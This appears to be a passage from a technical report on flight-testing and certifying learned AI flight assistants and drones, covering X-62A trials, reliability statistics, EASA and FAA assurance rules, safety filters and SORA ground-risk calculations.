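The first real flights should take place in an empty area, with someone ready to take over. They can reveal delays, vibration, sensor errors and handling that the simulator modelled incorrectly, but they can't safely include the most dangerous situations. During the development of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, test crews flew 279 scripted encounters, all arranged to keep the aircraft safely apart throughout. The flights still exposed performance problems, and the developers used the data to correct their simulation tools.

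The clearest example with learned software is the US programme that put combat agents on the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The agents flew the aircraft by themselves rather than altering a pilot's commands, but an assistant could go through much the same stages. Shield AI, which supplied some of the agents, lists simulation, tests with real aircraft hardware, and supervised flight as the three phases in *Autonomy for the World*. DARPA had planned to fly the agents on smaller aircraft first but skipped this step, which saved a year or more.

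AI agents piloted a fighter jet on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme practised dogfighting, and agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory practised combat at longer range. All the opponents were simulated, so a bad manoeuvre could not cause a collision with one.

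By September 2023 the DARPA programme had flown 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, as Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 flights before the dogfights with real aircraft, so the total may have been slightly higher. That month, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

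Several layers of protection made the test flights possible. Engagements had to stop at certain limits, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, according to Shield AI. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's safety trips, which engineers first proved in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits and steady the aircraft before handing control to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot said these protections kept the risk of every test no higher than that of normal F-16 flying.

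The automatic layer matters because a safety pilot may react too slowly. The 1,200 miles per hour was probably the closing speed, in which case the aircraft would close a 2,000-foot gap in just over a second.

The flights revealed problems that simulation had missed. In the first month, DARPA found some differences from the simulated results but no major problems. Pilots later noticed that Shield AI's agent approached its target too aggressively before firing. They suggested limiting the closing speed based on the distance to the target, and the engineers added this to the training, which made later flights safer and more precise. Aerospace America reports that teams often changed the software overnight and uploaded it while the aircraft was taxiing or already airborne.

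Safety pilots never had to take over from the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agents always stayed within their limits, because the safety trips could also intervene. The Air Force doesn't appear to have published how often the trips did.

The agents in these early flights received what DARPA's programme manager called "perfect" information instead of live sensor data. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent on the X-62A used data from an infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit that leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged. A test pilot took off, switched control to the agent and took control back to land. Aviation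 Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that by September mock dogfights within visual range had become routine for AI systems.

### Widening the allowed conditions

After the first flights, engineers relax the restrictions step by step. DARPA plans to start its F-16 agents on basic manoeuvres, then move to one-against-one combat at growing distances, and later to two and four aircraft on each side. Tests of a drone assistant might progress from calm air to wind, from experienced to novice pilots, and from an empty field to one with obstacles. Changing one condition at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. Engineers also have to test combinations, because novices flying in wind may have problems that wouldn't occur with either condition alone.

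A system that passes a difficult test can fail an easier one of the same kind, though engineers often assume otherwise. Li and colleagues found this in most of the eight open-source driving systems they tested. In simulated quadrotor flights by Zhang and colleagues, more flights succeeded at 5 metres per second than at 3, with or without the safety filter. A learned agent that flies safely in a wind of 8 metres per second therefore may not cope with a wind of 5 metres per second.

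The test programs in *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) automatically increase a disturbance, such as wind, to find the point where a controller fails. For a learned agent, engineers should also test values below that point and repeat each test. The then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School warns in Prince's *The AI Test Force* that a machine-learning algorithm may respond to the same request in completely different ways.

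The last stage of testing is long use by ordinary pilots. Airline crews flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, in unscripted encounters. These flights showed that the developers still needed to change its traffic alerts and adjust how it tracked other aircraft, even after millions of simulated encounters and the scripted flights.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent causes dangerous failures at an unknown constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

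e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

So even after 1,000 hours without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 333 hours. The table applies the same formula to the failure-rate targets for airliners. MCAS was classified using the same severity levels as those targets.

| Highest allowed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
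| 1 in 100,000 hours (major) | 300,000 | About 1 year |
| 1 in 10 million hours (hazardous) | 30 million | About 100 years |
| 1 in a billion hours (catastrophic) | 3 billion | About 10,000 years |

If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises from 300,000 hours to about 474,000. The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match real use and that nobody changes the software. Short series of flights provide weaker evidence. The 14 Guardrails passes can't rule out a failure probability of up to 19%, and 21 flights without a failure couldn't rule out one of up to 13%. The X-62A teams changed the agents between flights, so their record doesn't support even the 13% limit for any one version.

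Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because it would take far too much testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is still worthwhile where it is practical, and gives an example. These positions are compatible, because a few thousand hours of testing can still show that an agent is too dangerous to use, or good enough for a job where failures do little harm.

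Fast simulation can supply enough flight hours, but it only tests for faults that the simulator includes. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could simulate three billion hours in 125 days. If the simulator omits a sensor fault that causes a crash once in a million real hours, the true crash rate is at least a thousand times the target of one per billion hours, however many simulated hours pass without a crash.

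### Combining tests with proof and architecture

A safety filter reduces the amount of testing because the agent no longer has to meet the whole target. Suppose an agent gives a dangerous command at most once in 1,000 hours, which takes 3,000 failure-free hours to show. If a separate filter misses at most one dangerous command in 10,000, the combined rate is about one in 10 million hours:

(1 / 1,000) × (1 / 10,000) = 1 / 10,000,000

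Engineers could check the filter by injecting 30,000 representative dangerous commands and confirming that it catches every one. This is far less work than flying for 30 million hours, and they can do much of it in simulation. A proof that the filter's logic prevents a collision for every possible command reduces the work further. The flight tests then only need to show that the proof's assumptions hold, such as a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of no more than 0.2 seconds, which engineers can measure in every flight.

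Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the agent and the filter fail independently. Butler and Finelli criticise the same assumption about separately written programs that are supposed to back each other up. If one in 100 of the agent's dangerous commands comes from a camera fault that also makes the filter miss the danger, the combined rate rises to about one in 100,000 hours, a hundred times the calculated rate. Giving the filter its own sensor would remove that shared fault, but the agent and the filter could still fail together in fog or low sun.

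## How regulators approve learned functions in aircraft

A manufacturer that has tested an assistant, proved some of its properties and put a filter behind it still needs an aviation authority to accept the evidence. That authority is EASA in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both start from a method designed for software written by people, and a trained network fits only part of it.

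### From a hazard to a line of code

Engineers first list what each function does and what would happen if it failed or acted when it shouldn't. They rate the severity of the worst effect, and that rating sets the function's design assurance level (DAL), from A to E. The level determines how much evidence the developers must produce, mostly under the software standard DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe).

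| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Every condition inside every decision, each shown to matter by itself |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 26 | No set amount |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | Nothing |

An assistant's rank depends heavily on its authority. A false command may only be a nuisance if the assistant can move a light aircraft's elevator by just half a degree, but it could kill everyone on board if the assistant has full authority ten metres above a runway. The rank also depends on how the engineers expect the pilot to respond, which Boeing misjudged with MCAS.

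The developers trace every behaviour to a requirement. Suppose an assistant must never command a descent faster than 0.6 metres per second below a height of 2 metres. A programmer writes a line of code that caps the descent rate below that height. A tester sets the height to 1.9 metres, requests a descent of 0.8 metres per second and checks that the software commands 0.6. An inspector can trace the requirement to the code and the test, and back again. The developers have to explain or delete any line that doesn't trace to a requirement. Engineers also check how the software handles failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

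### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Engineers can still require a learned assistant to descend slowly near the ground and test whether it does. But they can't trace that requirement to particular weights in the network, because no single weight represents values such as 2 metres or 0.6 metres per second. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the two standards bodies' draft for machine learning, describes the same gap. The machine produces the low-level design, and nobody can trace that design directly to the function's purpose.

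Measuring how much code the tests execute also reveals little about a neural network's behavior. The program that runs a network is mostly a short loop that multiplies, adds and turns negative numbers into zero. One test picture executes every statement in it, and usually exercises both outcomes of the loop's only real decision, because some units receive positive numbers and others negative ones. A single picture could therefore meet the coverage target for level B while revealing almost nothing about how the network treats the next one.

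The requirements are also incomplete. Nobody can specify in pixels what something like a child on a landing pad looks like, so labelled examples have to take the place of a specification. If the people labelling the pictures consistently miss children in shadow, the network learns to miss them too, and a test that uses the same labels won't detect the error.

### EASA's levels and an agent that overrides the pilot

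EASA adds a second scale, for how much authority the AI has. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

- At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.
- At Level 1, it assists a person, who makes the decisions. A traffic detector that only alerts the pilot belongs here.
- At Level 2, it cooperates or collaborates with a person and can decide and act automatically under human oversight.
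- At Level 3, called advanced automation, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

An agent that alters a pilot's commands acts automatically, so it can't be EASA's Level 1. It would normally be Level 2, probably sublevel 2A, in which the AI helps people reach their own goal. In sublevel 2B, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, the human and the AI share a goal and an understanding of the situation. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's account of EASA's latest guidance, describes the most important condition for assistants, which is that at Level 2 the human keeps full control and can overrule the AI at any moment.

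The Monash landing drone's stick alone wouldn't meet that condition, because the agent always has half the authority, so the drone would need a disengage button. A learned version of the F-16's ground collision system is harder to classify. The pilot can switch it off, which suggests Level 2, but during the pull-ups that matter most the pilot may be unconscious and unable to oversee it. Level 3A covers AI decisions that a human can overrule, and Level 3B covers those that a human can't. Both describe automation that does the flying, and the scale suits a lasting division of work better than a system that takes control from the pilot for a few seconds.

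Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B before 2050.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's substitute for the broken part of the chain is learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. For a landing assistant the work would run roughly like this:

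1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component and define its operational design domain, the exact range of wind, light, surfaces and speeds it has to handle.
2. They collect data that cover this range, check the labels, and keep the training data separate from the test data.
3. They train the network and verify it on the test data, which completes the first V.
4. They convert the network into software for the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because rounding the weights to fit a smaller processor can change its answers.
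5. They test the result against the original requirements and check independently that the data and the earlier verification were adequate.

The declared domain partly makes up for the missing traceability. An inspector can check whether an output came from conditions the developers had covered, even if they can't trace it to a particular rule.

EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network could do on new data, according to Christensen and colleagues. A standard statistical bound shows how much a test set can deliver:

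true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of independent test examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a network that got 1% of the test pictures wrong might get 2.2% wrong in flight. At five pictures a second, that is almost 400 errors an hour. Regulators allow a "major" failure at most once in 100,000 hours, so the engineers would have to show that single errors do no harm, perhaps because the agent combines many pictures. That is difficult to show because a network that gets one picture wrong tends to get the next pictures of the same scene wrong too. The bound also assumes that the test pictures come from the same conditions as the flights.

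Reinforcement learning fits this process less well than supervised learning, in which each example comes with a correct answer. The Monash agent learned instead from a simulator, a reward and a set of surrogate pilots, so an inspector would have to judge whether all three were realistic. Under EASA's advice on AI tools, organisations may not need to qualify a tool if they fully and independently verify its output, but they do if they rely on the output unchecked. The same reasoning suggests that a surrogate pilot that only helps train an agent needs less scrutiny than one whose simulated landings serve as evidence for approval.

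EASA's proposals do not allow the network to keep learning in service. Developers can retrain it on the ground and introduce the new version as a controlled change. An agent could still adapt to the pilot's last few commands, as the landing drone does, because those commands are inputs and the weights stay fixed.

### What the pilot needs to know

EASA distinguishes operational explainability, which gives the pilot the right amount of information at the right moment, from development explainability, which gives engineers and accident investigators the technical detail. During an override near the ground, the pilot may only have time to notice a light or read two words, such as "obstacle below". An investigator would need the inputs, the agent's command, the filter's correction and what reached the motors.

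EASA warns that having a human in the loop is not enough by itself. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The engineers who assessed MCAS left out the alarms that a failed sensor sets off, so they could not show that the pilots' role was realistic in abnormal operations. EASA's ethics assessment also covers the risk that people lose skills, according to Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

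The first issue of the draft industry standard does not cover human factors. A company could follow it completely and still have no evidence on whether pilots work against the agent, misunderstand it or relax too much. These are among the most likely causes of an accident with an assistive agent. A separate report on human factors has a target date of 31 December 2026.

### The rules in December 2026

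None of the new European rules is in force yet. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. In September 2026, AVweb reported that the agency had not yet responded to the comments on it. The terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations EASA intends to amend, including those on airworthiness, pilot licensing and drones.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
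|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Second EASA proposal | Applying those requirements to each area of aviation | Planned for 2026; apparently not yet published |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Guidance that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Still a proposal; comments closed in August 2026 |
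| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Supervised learning with fixed weights, up to level C | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Principles and plans | Published in July 2024 |
| ASTM F3269 | Run-time assurance around complex functions | Published in 2017, revised in 2021 |

Manufacturers can still apply now. EASA writes special conditions, which are requirements for a single project, and says it already bases some of them on its earlier concept papers. The first candidates for approval only warn the crew. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected a runway-overrun alert to be approved first, followed by traffic detection. By June 2025, the developer of the traffic detector PilotEye had completed two of four audits for approval at level C, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025). CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence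 concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager later mentioned early 2026 as a possible approval date for a traffic detector. That date has also passed, apparently without an approval.

The proposed Issue 3, as mefby describes it, includes credit for a net safety benefit, which could matter a great deal for assistants. If an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. An assistant that prevents 80 crashes and causes 20 might qualify, and a drop from level B to level C would bring its hazard within the industry standard's limit. EASA would need to see both the number of crashes prevented and the number caused, not just the difference.

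The other idea is to collect experience in shadow operations, in which the system runs during real flights without acting. Engineers could count how often a shadowing agent would have opposed a pilot who was flying well, but they couldn't learn how pilots respond to being opposed, because the agent wouldn't change any commands.

The postponement of the EU's AI Act changes little for aircraft makers today. The Act's duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses it lists by name, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other laws already regulate, according to IntuitionLabs. The Act affects aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends EU aviation law so that legislators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules on AI. Manufacturers will therefore meet those requirements through EASA's rules, whenever these arrive. The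 later dates give EASA more time, but they don't reduce the evidence it can demand for current projects.

The FAA has published less detail. Its 31-page roadmap sets out seven principles, and The Air Current describes its approach as incremental, treating AI as a tool, not a human. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting and may degrade. It places responsibility on the system's designer and the AI's developer, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA planned to ask applicants, in a later policy statement, to disclose their use of AI early, and that it said it would be directly involved in AI projects because they are novel. The FAA was still developing guidance in July 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety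 Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report published in June 2026, says it was still unclear how to certify learned functions such as flight control and collision avoidance.

The target date for the joint standard has also slipped from June 2026 to the end of that year, and one ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard's earlier number, AS6983. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. The first issue of the standard therefore won't cover an agent trained by reinforcement learning, like the Monash one, even if its worst failure is only minor.

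The limit at level C also makes the first hazard rating very important. Boeing rated MCAS "major" in normal flight. If that had been the function's worst rating, the standard could have covered a learned version built on the same mistake about pilots.

### Approving the network or containing it

The alternative is to treat the network as untrusted and approve the filter around it. ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, describes a design like Simplex, in which developers concentrate their conventional evidence on the monitor, the switch and the trusted backup. Such a standard helps most when an authority accepts it as a way to comply with the law. The FAA did this in November 2026 with another ASTM standard, for 65 sections of its small-aeroplane rules (AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*). No authority seems to have accepted F3269 in this general way, so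 an applicant would have to argue for it project by project.

Conventional rules already give some credit for containment. Under ARP4754, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, two independent parts can share the protection against a catastrophic failure. If one part meets level A, the other can drop to level C. A level A filter could therefore lower the agent's requirement to level C, the highest level the draft machine-learning standard allows, provided that no shared sensor or computer can defeat both. The agent would still need approval at level C, and there is no finished standard for approving a reinforcement-learning agent at that level. F3269 is more useful there because it allows for a function that has not been assured to the level its hazard would normally require.

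Containment also concentrates the risk in the filter. A filter that can take full control near the ground can cause a catastrophe by acting on false data, so it needs level A for its false activations as well as its missed ones. Level A is realistic for a few hundred lines of code that compare a distance with a stopping distance, but much less so for a filter that has to recognise things in camera images.

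| Learned function | Can a simple filter catch its errors? | Route that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing out other aircraft to the pilot | No, because a missed aircraft leaves nothing to check | Approve the network |
| Steering a landing | Yes, if position and distances come from elsewhere | Contain it |
| Inferring which pad the pilot wants | Only the dangerous results | Contain it, and test the rest with people |
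| Imitating a complete table of advisories | Yes, by comparing them in advance | Check every entry, as Safety Nets do |
| Finding people below a drone | Only with another way of detecting people | Approve the network and add a different sensor |

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for containment. Conventional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of a critical component, which they consider infeasible for a learned one, so they want simpler and better understood components to guard it. They accept that many guards need machine learning themselves to perceive their surroundings, and that designers will often have to combine guards with direct assurance of the learned component.

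Christensen and colleagues report that conventional assurance has worked for some learned functions up to level C, such as recognising runway signs, but that standard methods are insufficient above that level. They cite a review that found no single method adequate at every level. For their own Safety Nets, they can treat agreement with the original table as proof that the network meets its requirements.

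Manufacturers mostly favour starting small. The industry committee, whose chairs come from Airbus and Thales, defends the level C limit and the ban on learning in flight as protection against the unknowns of a new technology, and it wants to leave existing standards unchanged. CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, says the European proposal sets safety expectations without prescribing a technology. Kairós Aeroespacial, which makes a cockpit decision aid, stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions. These positions suit companies whose first products advise or detect, but offer little to a company that wants to sell an agent with authority over the controls.

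The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, told Halldale that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical situations. It argued that nobody can inspect the reasoning of a black-box AI system after a failure, and that a system at the edge of its approved conditions may stop giving answers or produce a false one without alerting the crew.

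Those are good reasons to distrust a network that acts unchecked. They are weaker when a filter limits the network's outputs, because investigators can inspect the filter and its limits hold whatever the network outputs. The demand for sole human authority would also rule out a learned version of Auto GCAS, which has to act when a pilot is unconscious. The association's objection is strongest for an agent that keeps adjusting an alert pilot's commands.

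## How assisted drones are assessed for flight near people

Approval of a small drone usually starts with an assessment of the flight and the people beneath it, not the software. The same drone with the same learned assistant could fly over a suburb based on its designer's statement about the design, but would need a full type certificate to fly over a festival.

European rules sort drone flights into three categories. "Open" flights need no individual permission, but a 3-kilogram drone in that category can't fly over bystanders. "Certified" flights, such as those carrying passengers, need approvals like those for crewed aircraft. In the "specific" category between them, the operator assesses the risk of the flight and applies for an authorisation. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), published by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The current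 version is 2.5 (JARUS, 2024). The European version is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

SORA aims for fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have no part in the flight. Roughly, the calculation behind it is

deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × people in the area hit × share of impacts that kill

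For a drone up to a metre across, the method assumes that a crash affects 6.5 square metres and that most impacts kill.

### One drone over a town

Suppose a 3-kilogram multicopter, 1 metre across, flies at 15 metres per second over a suburb of 3,000 people per square kilometre. It stays below 50 metres, the pilot watches it from the ground, and a learned assistant adjusts the pilot's commands. The operator assesses the flight in ten steps, the first of which is to describe it.

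Step 2 rates the ground risk. The operator has to count people beyond the planned flight area too, because the drone may overshoot. EASA's suggested margin for a multicopter is

margin = 3 + 3 + 1 + v·t + v²/(2g·tan θ)

The fixed terms, which total 7 metres, allow for errors in satellite navigation, position holding and the map. The others cover the distance flown during the pilot's reaction time t, normally 1 second, and while braking at a tilt θ of up to 45 degrees. At 15 metres per second these distances are 15 and 11.5 metres, which brings the total to 33.5 metres. The operator adds a buffer for the fall, which in the simplest version is as wide as the greatest height the drone could reach (73 metres here) plus half the drone's width. The operator therefore counts people up to 107 metres outside the planned area. If the assistant resisted the pilot's braking for one second, the drone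 would need another 15 metres.

The ground risk class is based on the most crowded part of this area. For a drone up to 1 metre across with a top speed of up to 25 metres per second, the class is 5 below 5,000 people per square kilometre, 6 below 50,000 and 7 above that. Top speed here means the highest speed the designer allows anyone to command, because a drone that is out of control may not keep to 15 metres per second. If this drone could reach 28 metres per second, it would normally move up a class.

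Step 3 subtracts points for mitigations. One point corresponds to about a tenfold reduction in risk:

- **Sheltering** earns one point where buildings protect most people, since people spend at most about 10% of their time outdoors. It can earn two if the operator also flies only at times when even more people are indoors. It earns nothing over an outdoor crowd.
- **Restrictions on time and place**, such as crossing a market square only when it is quiet, earn one or two points. An operator can't combine them with the two-point version of sheltering.
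- **Watching the ground** and steering away from people earns one point.
- **A softer impact**, for example with a parachute, earns one or two points.

The suburb has many buildings, and EASA generally expects drones under 25 kilograms not to break through them, so the class falls from 5 to 4.

Steps 4 to 6 cover the risk of collision with crewed aircraft, which is rated from a (almost no traffic) to d. If the airspace over the suburb starts at c, keeping the drone in sight lowers the rating to b and also meets the requirement for avoiding other aircraft. A multicopter of this size counts as in sight up to 347 metres away.

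Step 7 combines both risks into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. The table assumes air risk b everywhere.

| | Suburb | City centre | Outdoor crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground risk class | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| After sheltering | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Assurance level | III | IV | VI |
| Main evidence for the design | Designer's statement | EASA design verification report | EASA type certificate |
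| Level with a one-point parachute | II | III | V |

Level III corresponds to about one loss of control per 1,000 hours, and level IV to one per 10,000. At level III, an operator can support some claims with 3,000 hours of test flights. That is about how many hours without a failure are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than one per 1,000 hours.

The levels are coarse. At 3,000 people per square kilometre, the area hit in a crash would contain 0.0195 people on average if everyone were outdoors, or about 0.002 with sheltering. With sheltering, one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours would cause about two deaths per million flight hours if everyone hit died, which is twice the target.

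Step 8 sets the containment requirement, which limits the chance of the drone escaping into neighbouring areas. Those areas extend as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres. For the suburban flight, low containment is enough unless there is an exceptionally large crowd nearby, such as a gathering of more than 400,000 people within a kilometre. A parachute that lowers the level to II can make this requirement stricter, because level II allows more frequent losses of control and a parachute doesn't stop a drone from flying away. With 100,000 people at a nearby event, for example, a drone with the parachute would need medium containment.

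In step 9 the operator works through 17 safety objectives, including training, maintenance and the pilot's controls. In step 10 the operator collects the evidence for the authority.

### Impact energy and the US injury limits

The drone's kinetic energy in level flight is

½ × 3 × 15² = 337.5 joules, or about 340

The US rules for small drones, Part 107, also limit injury directly. A drone can qualify for flight over people in one of these categories:

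- Category 1 covers drones of up to 250 grams, according to MTSU's *Task E. Operations Over People*, a university guide.
- In Category 2, the FAA requires that the drone cause less severe injury than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) on impact.
- Category 3 raises the figure to 25 foot-pounds (34 joules), as eCFR's *§ 107.130 Category 3 operations* sets out. It doesn't allow flight over open-air assemblies.
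- Category 4 is for drones with an airworthiness certificate.

The drone's kinetic energy is 23 times the Category 2 figure and 10 times the Category 3 figure, but the limits apply to the injury caused by energy transferred to a person. A drone transfers only part of its energy if it bends, breaks or strikes a glancing blow. Assuming the transferred energy does as much harm as it would from a rigid object, this drone would have to transfer less than 4.4% of its energy to meet the Category 2 limit, or less than 10% to meet the Category 3 limit. That seems unlikely in a direct hit without a parachute or padding.

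A drone that falls on someone can do more harm than one that hits them in level flight. A 3 kg drone gains 1,470 joules in a 50-metre fall, minus the energy lost to air resistance. An earlier version of the SORA guidance, published by Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, therefore told applicants to estimate a rotorcraft's impact energy from its terminal velocity, the steady speed it reaches when falling.

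The injury limits for Categories 2 and 3 also don't depend on how often a drone crashes. An assistant that prevented nine out of ten crashes would not help a drone qualify, though a lighter frame would. SORA covers both the frequency of crashes and their effects, so it gives developers more reason to show that their assistants work.

### Where the assistant enters the assessment

SORA has no separate objective for machine learning, and EASA's proposed AI rules are not yet in force. The evidence an operator needs therefore depends on the assistant's role in the safety case.

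An assistant that detects people below and helps the pilot avoid them could support the one-point reduction for watching the ground. The operator has to document the procedures and show that the cameras detect people reliably, to a standard the authority accepts. Tests should include children, shade and people partly hidden by trees. An assistant trained only to land accurately could not support this reduction.

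The ground risk class describes what happens after control is lost, so preventing crashes doesn't lower it. An assistant that corrects the pilot's mistakes would instead count towards the objectives on human error. One of these requires flight-envelope protection for the drone's speed and structural limits. At level III, the protection must handle any single mistaken command in normal conditions, while at level IV it must handle several mistakes and emergencies. The limits don't include distance from people, so a drone that meets the objective could still fly into someone.

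The assistant is also a new hazard. EASA considers a flight in control only while the crew can manage the situation without putting anyone in immediate danger. If the assistant keeps descending while the pilot tries to climb away from a child, the flight is out of control by this definition, even if every component works as designed. The designer should therefore list "descends against the pilot's command" as a failure, whatever causes it.

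At level III, the designer has to assess such hazards and minimise those caused by failures likely to occur at least once in the drone's life. The 2021 Monash agent inferred the wrong platform in about a fifth of landings, so an agent like it would probably make this error on its first day of use. At level IV, the designer also needs a plan for detecting failures and alerting the crew, and EASA checks the design. Even at level II, the designer of a novel or complex feature has to explain in writing how it works and how the design limits the harm if it fails.

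Finally, the operator can treat the assistant as untrusted and rely on an independent geofence, motor cut-off or parachute. A geofence around the flight area protects people outside it, but not a child on the landing pad inside. A parachute gets one point only if it reduces the risk of death by about 90% and no single failure can both cause the crash and make the parachute less effective, so the assistant and the parachute's trigger can't share a height sensor. Two points require a 99% reduction, automatic activation and verification by EASA.

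### When cutting the motors is dangerous

A motor cut-off makes sense when the ground below is empty and the drone is about to reach somewhere crowded. A crash into a crowd with one person per square metre would affect about six people, compared with an average of 0.002 in the sheltered suburb.

A drone keeps moving forward as it falls. If its motors are cut at 50 metres up while it is flying at 15 metres per second, it falls for 3.2 seconds and travels about 48 metres forward, ignoring air resistance. Cutting the motors 30 metres before the crowd would therefore drop the drone into it. Braking with working motors takes about 12 metres, plus the distance covered during any delay, so the system should try that first and cut the motors only if the drone doesn't respond while there is still room.

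A false cut-off over people turns a normal flight into a crash. EASA counts any unplanned termination as a loss of control, even inside the planned area. One false activation per 1,000 hours would use up the whole level III allowance for loss of control.

A parachute reduces the impact energy but doesn't make the landing harmless. If the drone descends at 5 metres per second in a wind of the same speed, it still lands with 75 joules of kinetic energy. It also drifts about 73 metres on the way down from its greatest possible height, so the operator has to recalculate the buffer.

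Neither device helps much close to the ground. A drone that loses power at 5 metres lands in one second with about 147 joules of energy from the fall alone, probably before a parachute has slowed it. Landing assistants intervene at these heights, so their backup should usually be to hover or climb with the motors running.

### The rules in December 2026

SORA 2.5 is the current European method, but approvals based on version 2.0 are still in use. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) allowed new applications under version 2.0 until 31 March 2026, and Norwegian authorisations last two years, so some could run into 2028. Britain's own version has been in effect since 23 April 2025, according to sUAS News' *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025).

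In the United States, routine drone flight beyond the pilot's sight still requires case-by-case permission. The FAA proposed general rules, Part 108, in August 2025. The final version had been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and was still unpublished days before the legal deadline of 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. A Transportation Department official said the final rule would be very close to the proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

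The most disputed part is who gives way. Drones would have priority over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Many commenters expected rules that change from place to place to cause confusion, according to Ray (2026) in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*.

Part 108 would probably matter little for the assistants described here. The proposed rule is meant for largely automated drones, with a "flight coordinator" monitoring the flight instead of a pilot giving stick commands that an assistant could correct. A pilot with an assistant would more often fly under Part 107, which doesn't require approval of the drone's software for ordinary flights.

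### What injury records show

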